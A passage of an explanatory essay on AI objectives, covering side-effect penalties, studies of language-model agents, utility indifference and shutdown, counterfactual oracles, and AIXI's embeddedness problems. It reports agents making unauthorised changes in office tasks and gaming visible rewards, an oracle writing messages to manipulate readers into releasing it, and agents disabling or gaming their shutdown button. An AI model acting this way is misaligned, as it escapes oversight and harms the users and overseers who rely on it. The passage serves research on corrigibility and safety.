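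Any such penalty needs a baseline for comparison, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) discusses several. Using the starting state as the baseline penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, which could give it a reason to stop people moving the furniture. Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted avoids this, but may penalise the agent repeatedly for a single action. After opening a door for someone, the agent could end the penalties by shutting it again. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalises the agent once for opening the door and never for standing still.

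Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, explain two ways to measure the change. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation extends the idea to a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not actually pursuing. If R(a) is the ordinary reward for action *a*, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could still do at auxiliary goal *i* afterwards, the agent maximises

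R(a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(nothing)

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 if it shoves a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, and 8 if it takes a slower route round the box. One auxiliary goal is to return the box to its place. The robot could score 10 on this goal now, but 0 once the box is stuck. Another is to reach the far door, on which it could score 10 either way. The penalty for shoving the box into the corner is λ times 10/20, or 0.5λ, so the robot goes round the box if λ is more than 4. If the door were the only auxiliary goal, the penalty would be zero and the robot would shove the box into the corner whatever the value of λ.

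The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from making itself more powerful. But it protects only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If the robot hurt someone without changing what it could do afterwards, the formula would not penalise it. The same paper mentions work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns the penalty from feedback. That agent still puts its task first, and reduces side effects only as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost performance.

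Overman and Bayati add that the original method gives designers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and raise λ after each observed harm and lower it after safe actions. In their tests, the rate of harm stayed close to the target. This approach is more useful for frequent small harms than for rare disasters, because λ rises only after someone notices a harm.

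When designers already know which side effects they want to prevent, they can add a penalty for them to the objective. *RLVP* (2026) describes agents that learned simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks. When training rewarded only the outcome, the agents solved the tasks but in nearly every episode broke unstated rules, such as checking a precondition before acting or not repeating a request after a refusal. Checking took an extra step and earned no reward. Penalising each violation that a computer could verify brought the violation rate close to zero, and success stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, although the small model rarely completed the task with or without it.

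| Method | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|
| Regular updates to the objective | A view of everything that matters, and time to react |
| Inverse reward design | The training environment, a range of possible rewards that includes roughly the right one, and an estimate of the designer's skill |
| Attainable utility preservation | A baseline action, auxiliary goals that involve what matters, and λ |
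| Overseers with an adjustable λ | The overseers' scores, and a way to notice harm |
| Penalties for broken rules | The rules, in a form that a computer can check |

### Side effects in language models

Researchers have begun to measure side effects in language models that act as agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on small grid puzzles that other researchers had designed as safety tests. In one puzzle, much like the example of the box in the corner, a visible score rewards reaching the goal, and a hidden score also deducts points for leaving the box where nobody can move it back. All four models scored 6 to 10 points lower on the hidden score than on the visible one. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 41.2 on the visible score and 34.8 on the hidden one, out of about 45 on each. This is weak evidence that the models disregard side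 effects, because the prompts did not mention the goal or suggest that the box mattered.

Another puzzle contains lava and has a changing layout. GPT-5-mini recognised the lava, but in one run it moved up into it because it wrongly thought it was in line with a safe gap. It was mistaken about its own position, whereas Alice's robot would enter lava because her reward had left lava out. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible scores, which widened the gap between visible and hidden scores across their experiments. The models could already find a strategy that scored well, and they settled on it before trying safer ones.

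*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a larger test with ordinary office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and a program compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the model made at least one change that was not on the list. For instance, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

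Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, or 4.1% excluding ambiguous tasks. In one ambiguous task, the user asked the model to forward Alice's email, but two of her emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, so any change before asking counted as a violation, and the program automatically treated the goal as achieved. The test measures whether changes were authorised, not how much harm they did, so an unwanted comment counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

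Models that completed more tasks did not reliably cause fewer side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Task completion rates alone would have given little reason to prefer either model.

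## An agent that acts as if an event cannot happen

Designers usually leave things out of an objective by accident, but they can also make an agent disregard something on purpose. The usual reason is that most agents would have a reason to stop people from pressing their off switch, so a designer might want an agent to plan as though nobody ever will. One way is to give the agent a false belief. Stuart Armstrong found a way to get the same behaviour from an agent whose beliefs are all true, which makes beliefs and objectives harder to tell apart than the vase example suggested.

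### Disregard without a false belief

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to set them off if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would disable the detonator first. Armstrong proposes changing how much the AI values the explosion. Suppose the AI expects to score 80 if the explosives don't go off and 5 if they do. Adding 75 to its score in every future with an explosion makes its expected score 80 either way, so it gains nothing by disabling the detonator. The designers don't have to understand the rest of its objective to do this.

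In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. They proved that until the agent learns whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press it.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this behaviour "effective disbelief" and explains it with a coin. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who thinks it may well land heads, but who receives the same fixed reward whenever it does, will bet the same way, because losing the bet doesn't change that reward.

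Let Z be the event that the agent should disregard. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

E[U | a, not Z] = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(s) / P(not Z)

where the sum covers only the outcomes *s* in which Z does not happen. The world model P still gives Z its true probability. Designers can produce this behaviour by setting U to a constant *c* in every outcome that includes Z. The agent's expected utility is then

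P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[U | a, not Z]

If no action changes the probability of Z, the first term is the same for every action, and the second term is a fixed multiple of the quantity above. Both formulas therefore rank the actions in the same order. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this only for events the agent cannot influence, which they call "unriggable".

The main example is a robot at a concert. It gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Staff check 1% of the audience, correct any mistake and deduct a point for it. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it about 0.99 points per person, against 0.50 if it judges honestly. If the designers count its rewards only when staff check, the robot gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults, even though it still knows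 that staff will probably not check.

### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It could still affect the world, because a clever enough answer might persuade its readers to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes the oracle's motive to do this. On a small random share of questions, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true result, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. They call this an erasure. On every other question, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

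Suppose the chance of erasure is 1%. An honest forecast would score 9 for accuracy, and a message written to talk people into releasing the oracle would score 2.

| Answer | Reward if people read it (99%) | Reward if the machine erases it (1%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 0 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Manipulative message | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

If the oracle earned 10 points for getting out and the message were sure to work, the message would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92. With the erasure rule, the message is worth less than the forecast. Dividing the last column by 0.01 gives 9 and 2, the scores the oracle would expect if erasure were certain. The oracle chooses as if nobody will read its answer, although it is 99% sure that somebody will and may know exactly how the message would affect that reader.

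The oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. So a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would look for one that comes true when people read it, which for this company is 10.5.

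The design works only for questions that a machine can score without anyone seeing the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer has been erased. Users must also not ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. In the online discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asks how anyone could build a scoring system that is secure against a superintelligence.

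*Oracle paper* considers whether an oracle might give the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads it. The reply is that each question is a separate episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer, and the oracle cares only about the current episode. The oracle's safety therefore depends on its having exactly that objective.

### Two agents and a flood

Suppose two agents must each choose whether to store grain beside a river or on a hill. The riverside store is worth 100 if the river stays within its banks and 0 if it floods. The hill store is worth 90 either way. One agent assigns a flood zero probability. The other assigns it the correct probability, 30%, but values every outcome with a flood at 50.

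| Agent | Riverside store | Hill store | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a flood 30% and cares about the grain | 70 | 90 | Hill |
| Gives a flood 0% | 100 | 90 | Riverside |
| Gives a flood 30% and values all flood outcomes at 50 | 85 | 78 | Riverside |

The last two agents make the same choice here, and would do so whatever the stores were worth. They also make the same bets on the flood. Both will accept a bet that pays 1 if the river stays within its banks and loses 1,000 if it floods, and neither will pay anything for flood insurance. An observer who inferred their beliefs from their bets would conclude that both think a flood is impossible.

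The two agents differ if they can affect the river. Opening a sluice that raises the chance of a flood to 60% makes no difference to the agent with the false belief, but for the other agent it lowers the value of the riverside store from 85 to 70. If that other agent valued floods at 150 instead of 50, it would open the sluice.

As the two agents illustrate, the choice rule uses only the product of probability and utility. If one agent gives a state of the world twice the probability that another does, but values everything that could happen in it half as much, the products are equal. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors, April and Autumn, who once thought that research on AI alignment had a 0.001% chance of doing as much good as saving 10 billion lives. That made the research worth 100,000 lives, and they gave their money elsewhere. Both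 now value it at a billion lives and fund it. April has changed her estimate of the chance, which must now be 10% if she values success as before. Autumn has changed her moral view, and she must now value success at 100 trillion lives if her estimate of the chance is the same. An observer couldn't tell from their donations alone which of them had changed her values.

Economists have long known of this problem. Tsakas (2025) writes that someone's choices between bets reveal their beliefs only if we assume that money is worth the same to them in every state of the world. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed. She would value extra money more if he recovered and they could enjoy it together. If she thinks his chances of recovery are even, but money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, she will bet as if he were twice as likely to recover as not.

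The difference doesn't show in how the wife's bets change with new evidence. Suppose a doctor finds a sign that is three times as common in patients who recover. The wife now believes the odds of recovery are 3 to 1, but bets as if they were 6 to 1. A woman who started with odds of 2 to 1 and valued money equally whether or not the patient recovered would also bet at 6 to 1.

This limits the test from the vase example, which asked whether correct information would change what a robot does. The test still works for most false beliefs. An agent that gave the flood a probability of one in a million would move its grain to the hill if the river rose far enough, but one that valued all floods equally would not. However, Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An agent that gives the flood exactly zero will leave its grain by the river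 however much evidence it sees, so the test would mistake its false belief for a lack of interest. (An agent whose world model has no way to represent a flood would look much the same.)

The separation can still be meaningful. If the owner replaces both agents' objectives with one that values the grain in every outcome, the agent that gave the flood a 30% probability moves to the hill at once, while the one that gave it zero stays by the river. The two agents need different repairs, although their earlier choices didn't show this. *Realism and representations in decision theory* likewise argues that different descriptions of an agent can produce the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

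### Behaviour does not determine an objective

The comparison so far assumes that both agents maximise perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask what an observer could infer about a person from what that person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes errors of both belief and planning.

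Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The robot that broke the vase might be good at pursuing an objective that ignores vases, or it might value vases highly and be consistently terrible at protecting them. The dispute between Pinker and his opponents could be restated this way, with one side blaming the planner and the other blaming the reward.

It seems natural to prefer the simpler explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that:

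- The person has no preferences and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what the list contains, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing what the list contains, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Adding two minus signs to a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also gives another explanation of nearly the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and plans to get the opposite of what they want.

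Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include a great deal about how people go wrong. For instance, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results hold for programming languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program, but someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

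An assistant trying to serve this person could do badly because of the uncertainty. Whatever the assistant does, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible case under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

### Added assumptions, known goals and internal evidence

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which the paper calls "normative assumptions". An observer might assume, for example, that people who cry out after dropping a vase did not want to drop it. With a few assumptions like this, the observer could infer much of the rest about people's aims and mistakes from data.

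Watching an agent perform several tasks helps an observer infer its goals only if the observer already knows something else about it. If the agent is known to be fully rational, watching it in enough different environments can reveal its reward function. But if its rationality is unknown, the observer can explain the new behaviour as easily as the old by assuming that the agent plans in a strange way.

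Knowing an agent's goals is more useful. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that are given goals and achieve them nearly as often as the best possible agent would. The paper proves that an observer can recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two ways, and the agent's choice shows which way it treats as more likely to succeed.

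The same method could tell the two grain agents apart if they accepted new goals. Each would be given the goal of getting a parcel, and could either wait for one that arrives only if the river floods or spin a wheel with a 25% chance of winning one. The agent that assigns a flood a 30% probability would wait, and the other would spin the wheel. Raising the chance of winning on the wheel until the first agent switched would reveal its 30% estimate.

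The precision depends on how capable the agent is. If P is the true probability of some change in the environment, the error in the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.3, *n* is 51 and δ is 4%, the error is at most about 0.09. With *n* at 201, it is at most about 0.05. But if P is 0.001, the bound with *n* at 51 is about 0.006, six times P. An agent could therefore be very capable by this standard and still treat a rare event as impossible.

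The theorem recovers the true behaviour of the environment, not what the agent believes about it. To recover those beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the agent's planner is nearly optimal according to the agent's own model. The original proof also requires the agent to observe its environment fully, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation.

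In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether it makes sense to speak of a language model's beliefs. They use some of a model's answers to infer a single hidden number, its degree of belief, and then use that number to predict the model's answers to new prompts. The predictions are good for highly capable models and generally improve with capability. Smolin and Wilder also study how far models follow the payoffs they are told to use, which matters because the method of supplying known goals fails if a model quietly pursues different ones.

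Researchers can also look inside a model, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes on models that move through a grid with a key and a locked door. The probes estimate where the model represents itself as being, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, and the study compares these estimates with what the model does. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) instead feeds an internal representation into a separate run of the model many times and counts how often a particular belief, such as "Paris", comes out.

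Probes can track what a model treats as true, even when the model is wrong. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models false facts through prompts or further training. Probes trained to separate true statements from false ones then tended to classify the implanted facts as true and the real ones as false.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a version of the flood problem in a model that spreads its choices almost evenly over the options. The model may have the wrong belief about what a user wants, or it may have the right one and correctly calculate that the options are about equally good. Probes can read the belief but can't show whether it affects the choice, so the researchers change the belief inside the model and see whether its choices change.

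This would distinguish the two grain agents. Raising the first agent's probability of a flood from zero to 30% would send it to the hill, while raising the second's from 30% to 90% would not change what it does. But the experimenter has to know which part of the network stores the belief, and a probe needs labelled examples to find it. Richens and colleagues also point out that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the trained probe.

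### What the agent fails to prepare for

An agent that disregards an event will not give up anything to prepare for it. The grain agent that values all floods equally won't buy sandbags, even though it puts the chance of a flood at three in ten. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop safely when someone presses its shutdown button, but it won't if doing so adds even the slightest cost or delay. Their formula compensates the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown, so a dangerous shutdown is no worse for the agent than a safe one.

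The compensation creates a stranger problem if the agent can influence the button. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent evaluates this plan by considering only the cases in which nothing presses the button, and in all of those the coin has landed heads. So it expects 10 points from building the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that could not reach the button might plan to do something destructive if the coin landed tails, so that people would press the button.

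The formula also works poorly when the event becomes almost certain. If an agent that considers only futures without a flood hears rushing water outside the door, it has to plan for the unlikely futures in which the noise has some other cause. If the probability of no flood reaches zero, the formula divides zero by zero. For this reason Armstrong recommended tying the indifference to something that stays random, such as a quantum measurement.

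Some of these faults may be unavoidable. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (Audere, 2023) proves that no agent can reliably be even weakly indifferent to an event such as shutdown and also bet sensibly when its options make that event equally likely. Armstrong also warned that an agent able to rewrite itself might undermine its own indifference. In one of his later designs with O'Rourke, the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction that keeps it indifferent.

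Newer designs instead disregard their own effect on how long they will run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between a long life and a short one. In a simple grid world, such an agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but it has only a 50% chance of pressing a button that would give it more time, even if the extra time would let it collect a thousand more coins. Thorstad compares it to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

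## AIXI and the anvil: an ideal agent that cannot represent its own machinery

An agent might ignore a flood because it gives the flood zero probability, or because none of the possible worlds it considers contains a flood. The worlds to which an agent can assign probability are its hypothesis class. Evidence can shift probability among these worlds but cannot add new ones. The best-known example of such a gap is in AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers an enormous class of worlds and never makes a calculation error, but the class excludes any world in which AIXI runs on a computer that something could break.

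### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI sends an action *a* to its environment and gets back a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. It doesn't know which environment it faces, so it considers every one that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for an environment μ, that environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI's forecast is the weighted sum of all their forecasts:

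ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here μ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the probability that μ produces those percepts in response to those actions. AIXI follows the policy, or complete plan for every situation, that has the highest expected reward under ξ. If *m* is the last step it cares about, its action at step *t* is the one that achieves

max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

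This is the choice rule again, with ξ as the world model and total reward as the objective. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might come next, and each "max" stands for a choice AIXI will make later.

Suppose only two environments still fit what AIXI has seen, with programs of 10 and 13 bits. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The left button gives a reward of 1 in both. The right button gives nothing in the shorter one and 5 in the longer one. With one turn left, AIXI presses left, because the right button's expected reward is only 5/9. With ten turns left, it tries the right button first. Its expected total is then 8/9 × 9 + 1/9 × 50, or about 13.6, compared with 10 from pressing left every time. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it calculates when exploring raises its expected total reward.

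Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use the same weights to measure the intelligence of any policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist that scores 1 in a single environment of 30 bits gains less than a billionth of a point, while an agent that scores 0.5 in an environment of 5 bits gains 1/64. Legg and Hutter therefore give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum.

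A maximal score doesn't protect an agent from fatal choices. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A player who has missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. AIXI could die this way too, and nobody would call that a flaw. The anvil is a more serious problem because it concerns something AIXI may be unable to learn.

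### Outside its own hypotheses

AIXI cannot simulate itself. Its hypothesis class contains only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can compute AIXI's choices because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per move. AIXItl needs roughly t × 2^l steps per move, so it is also outside its own class.

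The formula puts AIXI outside the world in a second way. Actions enter each hypothetical environment from outside, and the chain of "max" terms assumes that AIXI will be there to make the best choice at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to alter the player. Researchers call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast it with an embedded agent, which has to reason about itself as another physical system whose parts can be modified.

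Suppose someone had a magical computer that could run AIXI, put it in a robot and rewarded it for scientific discoveries. The robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem. AIXI could predict the anvil's fall and the dent in the robot's head very accurately, but none of the hypotheses it considers represents its choices as being made by the computer inside that head.

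AIXI can represent something that works like death. It considers worlds in which the screen goes black and the reward stays at zero forever, whatever it does. For an agent that cares only about reward, such a world is as bad as death. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also notes that AIXI's environments may stop producing percepts, which one can read as the agent's death. Bensinger's 2014 dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*, therefore overstates the problem when it says that AIXI will treat its own death as impossible. The dispute is about whether AIXI would ever connect a deathlike outcome with anvils strongly enough to avoid them.

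Bensinger thinks AIXI would not come to expect that an anvil could end its experience, because it gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program describes AIXI's experience so far and carries on in the usual way, while another describes the same experience but makes everything stop when an anvil lands. If the second needs an extra 20 bits to describe the stop, it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so nothing AIXI sees before then changes the ratio. We find it obvious that a crushed computer stops computing, but only because we already think of the computer as the thing that does the thinking.

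A reader of the dialogue suggested putting several AIXItl agents in one room with mirrors and letting each read the others' inputs. One of them might find that the shortest explanation of all the inputs treats its own machine like the rest. If somebody then crushed one machine and the others read garbage from it, they would have a reason to avoid anvils. Another reader objected that when one agent is destroyed, a survivor just receives one more percept, and its own input continues. That is true, but the survivor might still learn from the percept. A short program that simulates the whole room and reads every agent's input in the same way would predict garbage for the survivor too if its machine were crushed. Whether such a program would be the shortest depends on details that neither reader settled.

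### Whether training can teach caution

The natural remedy is to punish AIXI a little whenever it lifts an anvil. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, points out that AIXI generalises very well from examples, so if eight dangerous things each hurt more as it gets closer, it should be wary of a ninth.

Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict what its programmers consider dangerous, because they are the ones who give the punishments. If they have never thought of some exotic hazard, AIXI may correctly predict that nobody will press the punishment button, and walk into the hazard.

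The punishments are also small and temporary, while destruction is large and permanent. AIXI might suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jump to test this, for the same reason it tried the right button above. To prevent this, the programmers would have to make it expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could ever earn. Avoiding that punishment might then dominate everything it did.

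AIXI may also notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment. It will then suspect that the edge of the cliff is harmless when nobody is there to press the button, and it will confirm this when it gets the chance to check. Its training would have taught it a false belief about cliffs, which a good learner would discard.

As with the smiley faces, the labels fit more than one rule. "Avoid what destroys the machine" and "avoid what makes people press the button" agree on every training example. Here, though, AIXI can form only a Cartesian version of the first rule, in which something outside AIXI stops responding.

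Bensinger would prefer each hypothesis to instead describe a lawful world, together with a "bridge" that matches physical events in that world to the agent's experiences. The agent would look for the simplest world that contains something like itself. He admits that this proposal is informal and may have undiscovered flaws.

### Souls, pain and a second way to remember

Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He told the researcher Cole Wyeth that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. This is a fair reply to the claim that a false theory of the self must lead to self-destruction, but people also feel pain. A reader of Wyeth's account pointed out that people who cannot feel pain do destroy themselves in roughly this way. They poke out an eye to see how others react, or walk on an injured foot until they lose it. Wyeth answered that engineers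 can wire a robot's sensors to lower its reward when something damages it, without giving AIXI a description of its body. That would help AIXI avoid damage that comes with some warning, but not a single fatal blow.

Wyeth and Hutter eventually found that they had been talking about slightly different agents. Under the usual definition, AIXI picks the best policy from the start. This determines what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could produce, but not what it does after actions it would never have chosen. Those actions matter here because tampering with AIXI's hardware might make the robot's arm do something AIXI did not choose.

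The obvious way to extend the definition is to take the actual past actions as given and choose the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a foolish friend play a game badly and then being handed the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. The other way is to ignore the actual actions. At every step, AIXI recalculates what it would have chosen after the percepts it received, and treats those choices as its past actions.

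Suppose AIXI can see its robot's arm, and engineers sometimes hold a magnet near the robot's processor, which makes the arm move right regardless of what AIXI chooses.

| Turn | Magnet | AIXI's choice | Arm's movement | Record of real actions | Record of recalculated choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Away | Left | Left | Left, saw left | Left, saw left |
| 2 | Near | Left | Right | Right, saw right | Left, saw right |
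| 3 | Away | Right | Right | Right, saw right | Right, saw right |
| 4 | Near | Left | Right | Right, saw right | Left, saw right |

In the record of real actions, the arm always does what the action dictates, so the magnet seems to have no effect. AIXI forecasts percepts given actions, not the actions themselves. In the record of recalculated choices, the arm twice fails to do what the choice dictates, both times with the magnet near. The simplest explanation is that magnets interfere with the arm, which gives an agent whose reward depends on its arm a reason to keep magnets away. If the agent also knows enough physics, it can infer that an anvil would interfere more severely and permanently.

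Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls the second version "hardened AIXI" and illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

Wyeth also proved a theorem about the repair. For each action AIXI might choose, let *f* give the probability that tampering turns it into each possible real action. Let μ be the outside world, and let μ_f be a world that alters AIXI's choices according to *f* and passes them on to μ. He showed that hardened AIXI with tampered actions in μ receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an untampered AIXI in μ_f, so the two have the same expected reward. If a program can compute the tampering, μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI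 can learn about it as it learns about anything else.

The theorem doesn't prove that AIXI will leave the anvil alone. An untampered AIXI in μ_f can still make a fatal choice from ignorance, as the player with the $10 notes did. For the anvil, Wyeth gives only an informal argument. It assumes that engineers tamper with the machine harmlessly before they give it any power, and that the machine has plenty of data about the outside world. Even then, AIXI never believes that its choices depend on its processor. It believes that a free choice sometimes fails to reach the arm. This belief is false, but it still leads AIXI to protect the processor.

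The repair also assumes that the machine can recalculate its past choices perfectly. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, and after an upgrade the choices it recalculates might differ from the ones it made. Wyeth thinks it might then treat its old mistakes as tampering and seek more computing power to prevent them, but he couldn't prove this.

### When the agent also predicts itself

Another way to put AIXI into its world is to let it predict its own actions and percepts together as one sequence. Many people had assumed that this fails, but Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof, so he and Hutter looked for one. They called the new agent joint AIXI.

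However, the class still contains no program that can compute AIXI's actions. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about those actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They used one of the simplest possible environments, where each percept copies the last action.

They showed that joint AIXI can fail to learn even this. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero. The original AIXI avoids this because the copying environment starts with a fixed share of the weight and never makes a wrong prediction, so it keeps at least that share. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis's weight also depends on how well it accounts for the actions.

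A small change to the probabilities restores much of the learning. Some programs stop without producing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter showed that with normalisation, the agent eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in the class with near certainty, even when an adversary picks the actions. It follows that in the copying example, the original joint AIXI keeps some probability on the sequence ending, but eventually expects the right percept if another one comes.

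Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Nobody knows whether the failure would make joint AIXI behave badly in practice, because no program can generate the adversary's actions and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

### Intelligence relative to a programming language

AIXI also has a weakness unrelated to its hardware. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can matter enormously for AIXI.

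Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any policy that a program can carry out, however silly, and choose a language in which one of the shortest programs describes a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. They call this outcome hell. While the agent follows the policy, the hell world makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of worlds, so no observation can count against it.

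Suppose AIXI's prior gives 100 times as much weight to a "hell", where deviating from a particular policy ends all reward, as to all other worlds combined. The hell then has a probability of about 99%. On a scale from 0 to 1, deviating is worth at most 0.0099, even if it would lead to a perfect life in the other worlds. If AIXI expects 0.02 from following the policy, it will follow it. With a prior of this kind, AIXI might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

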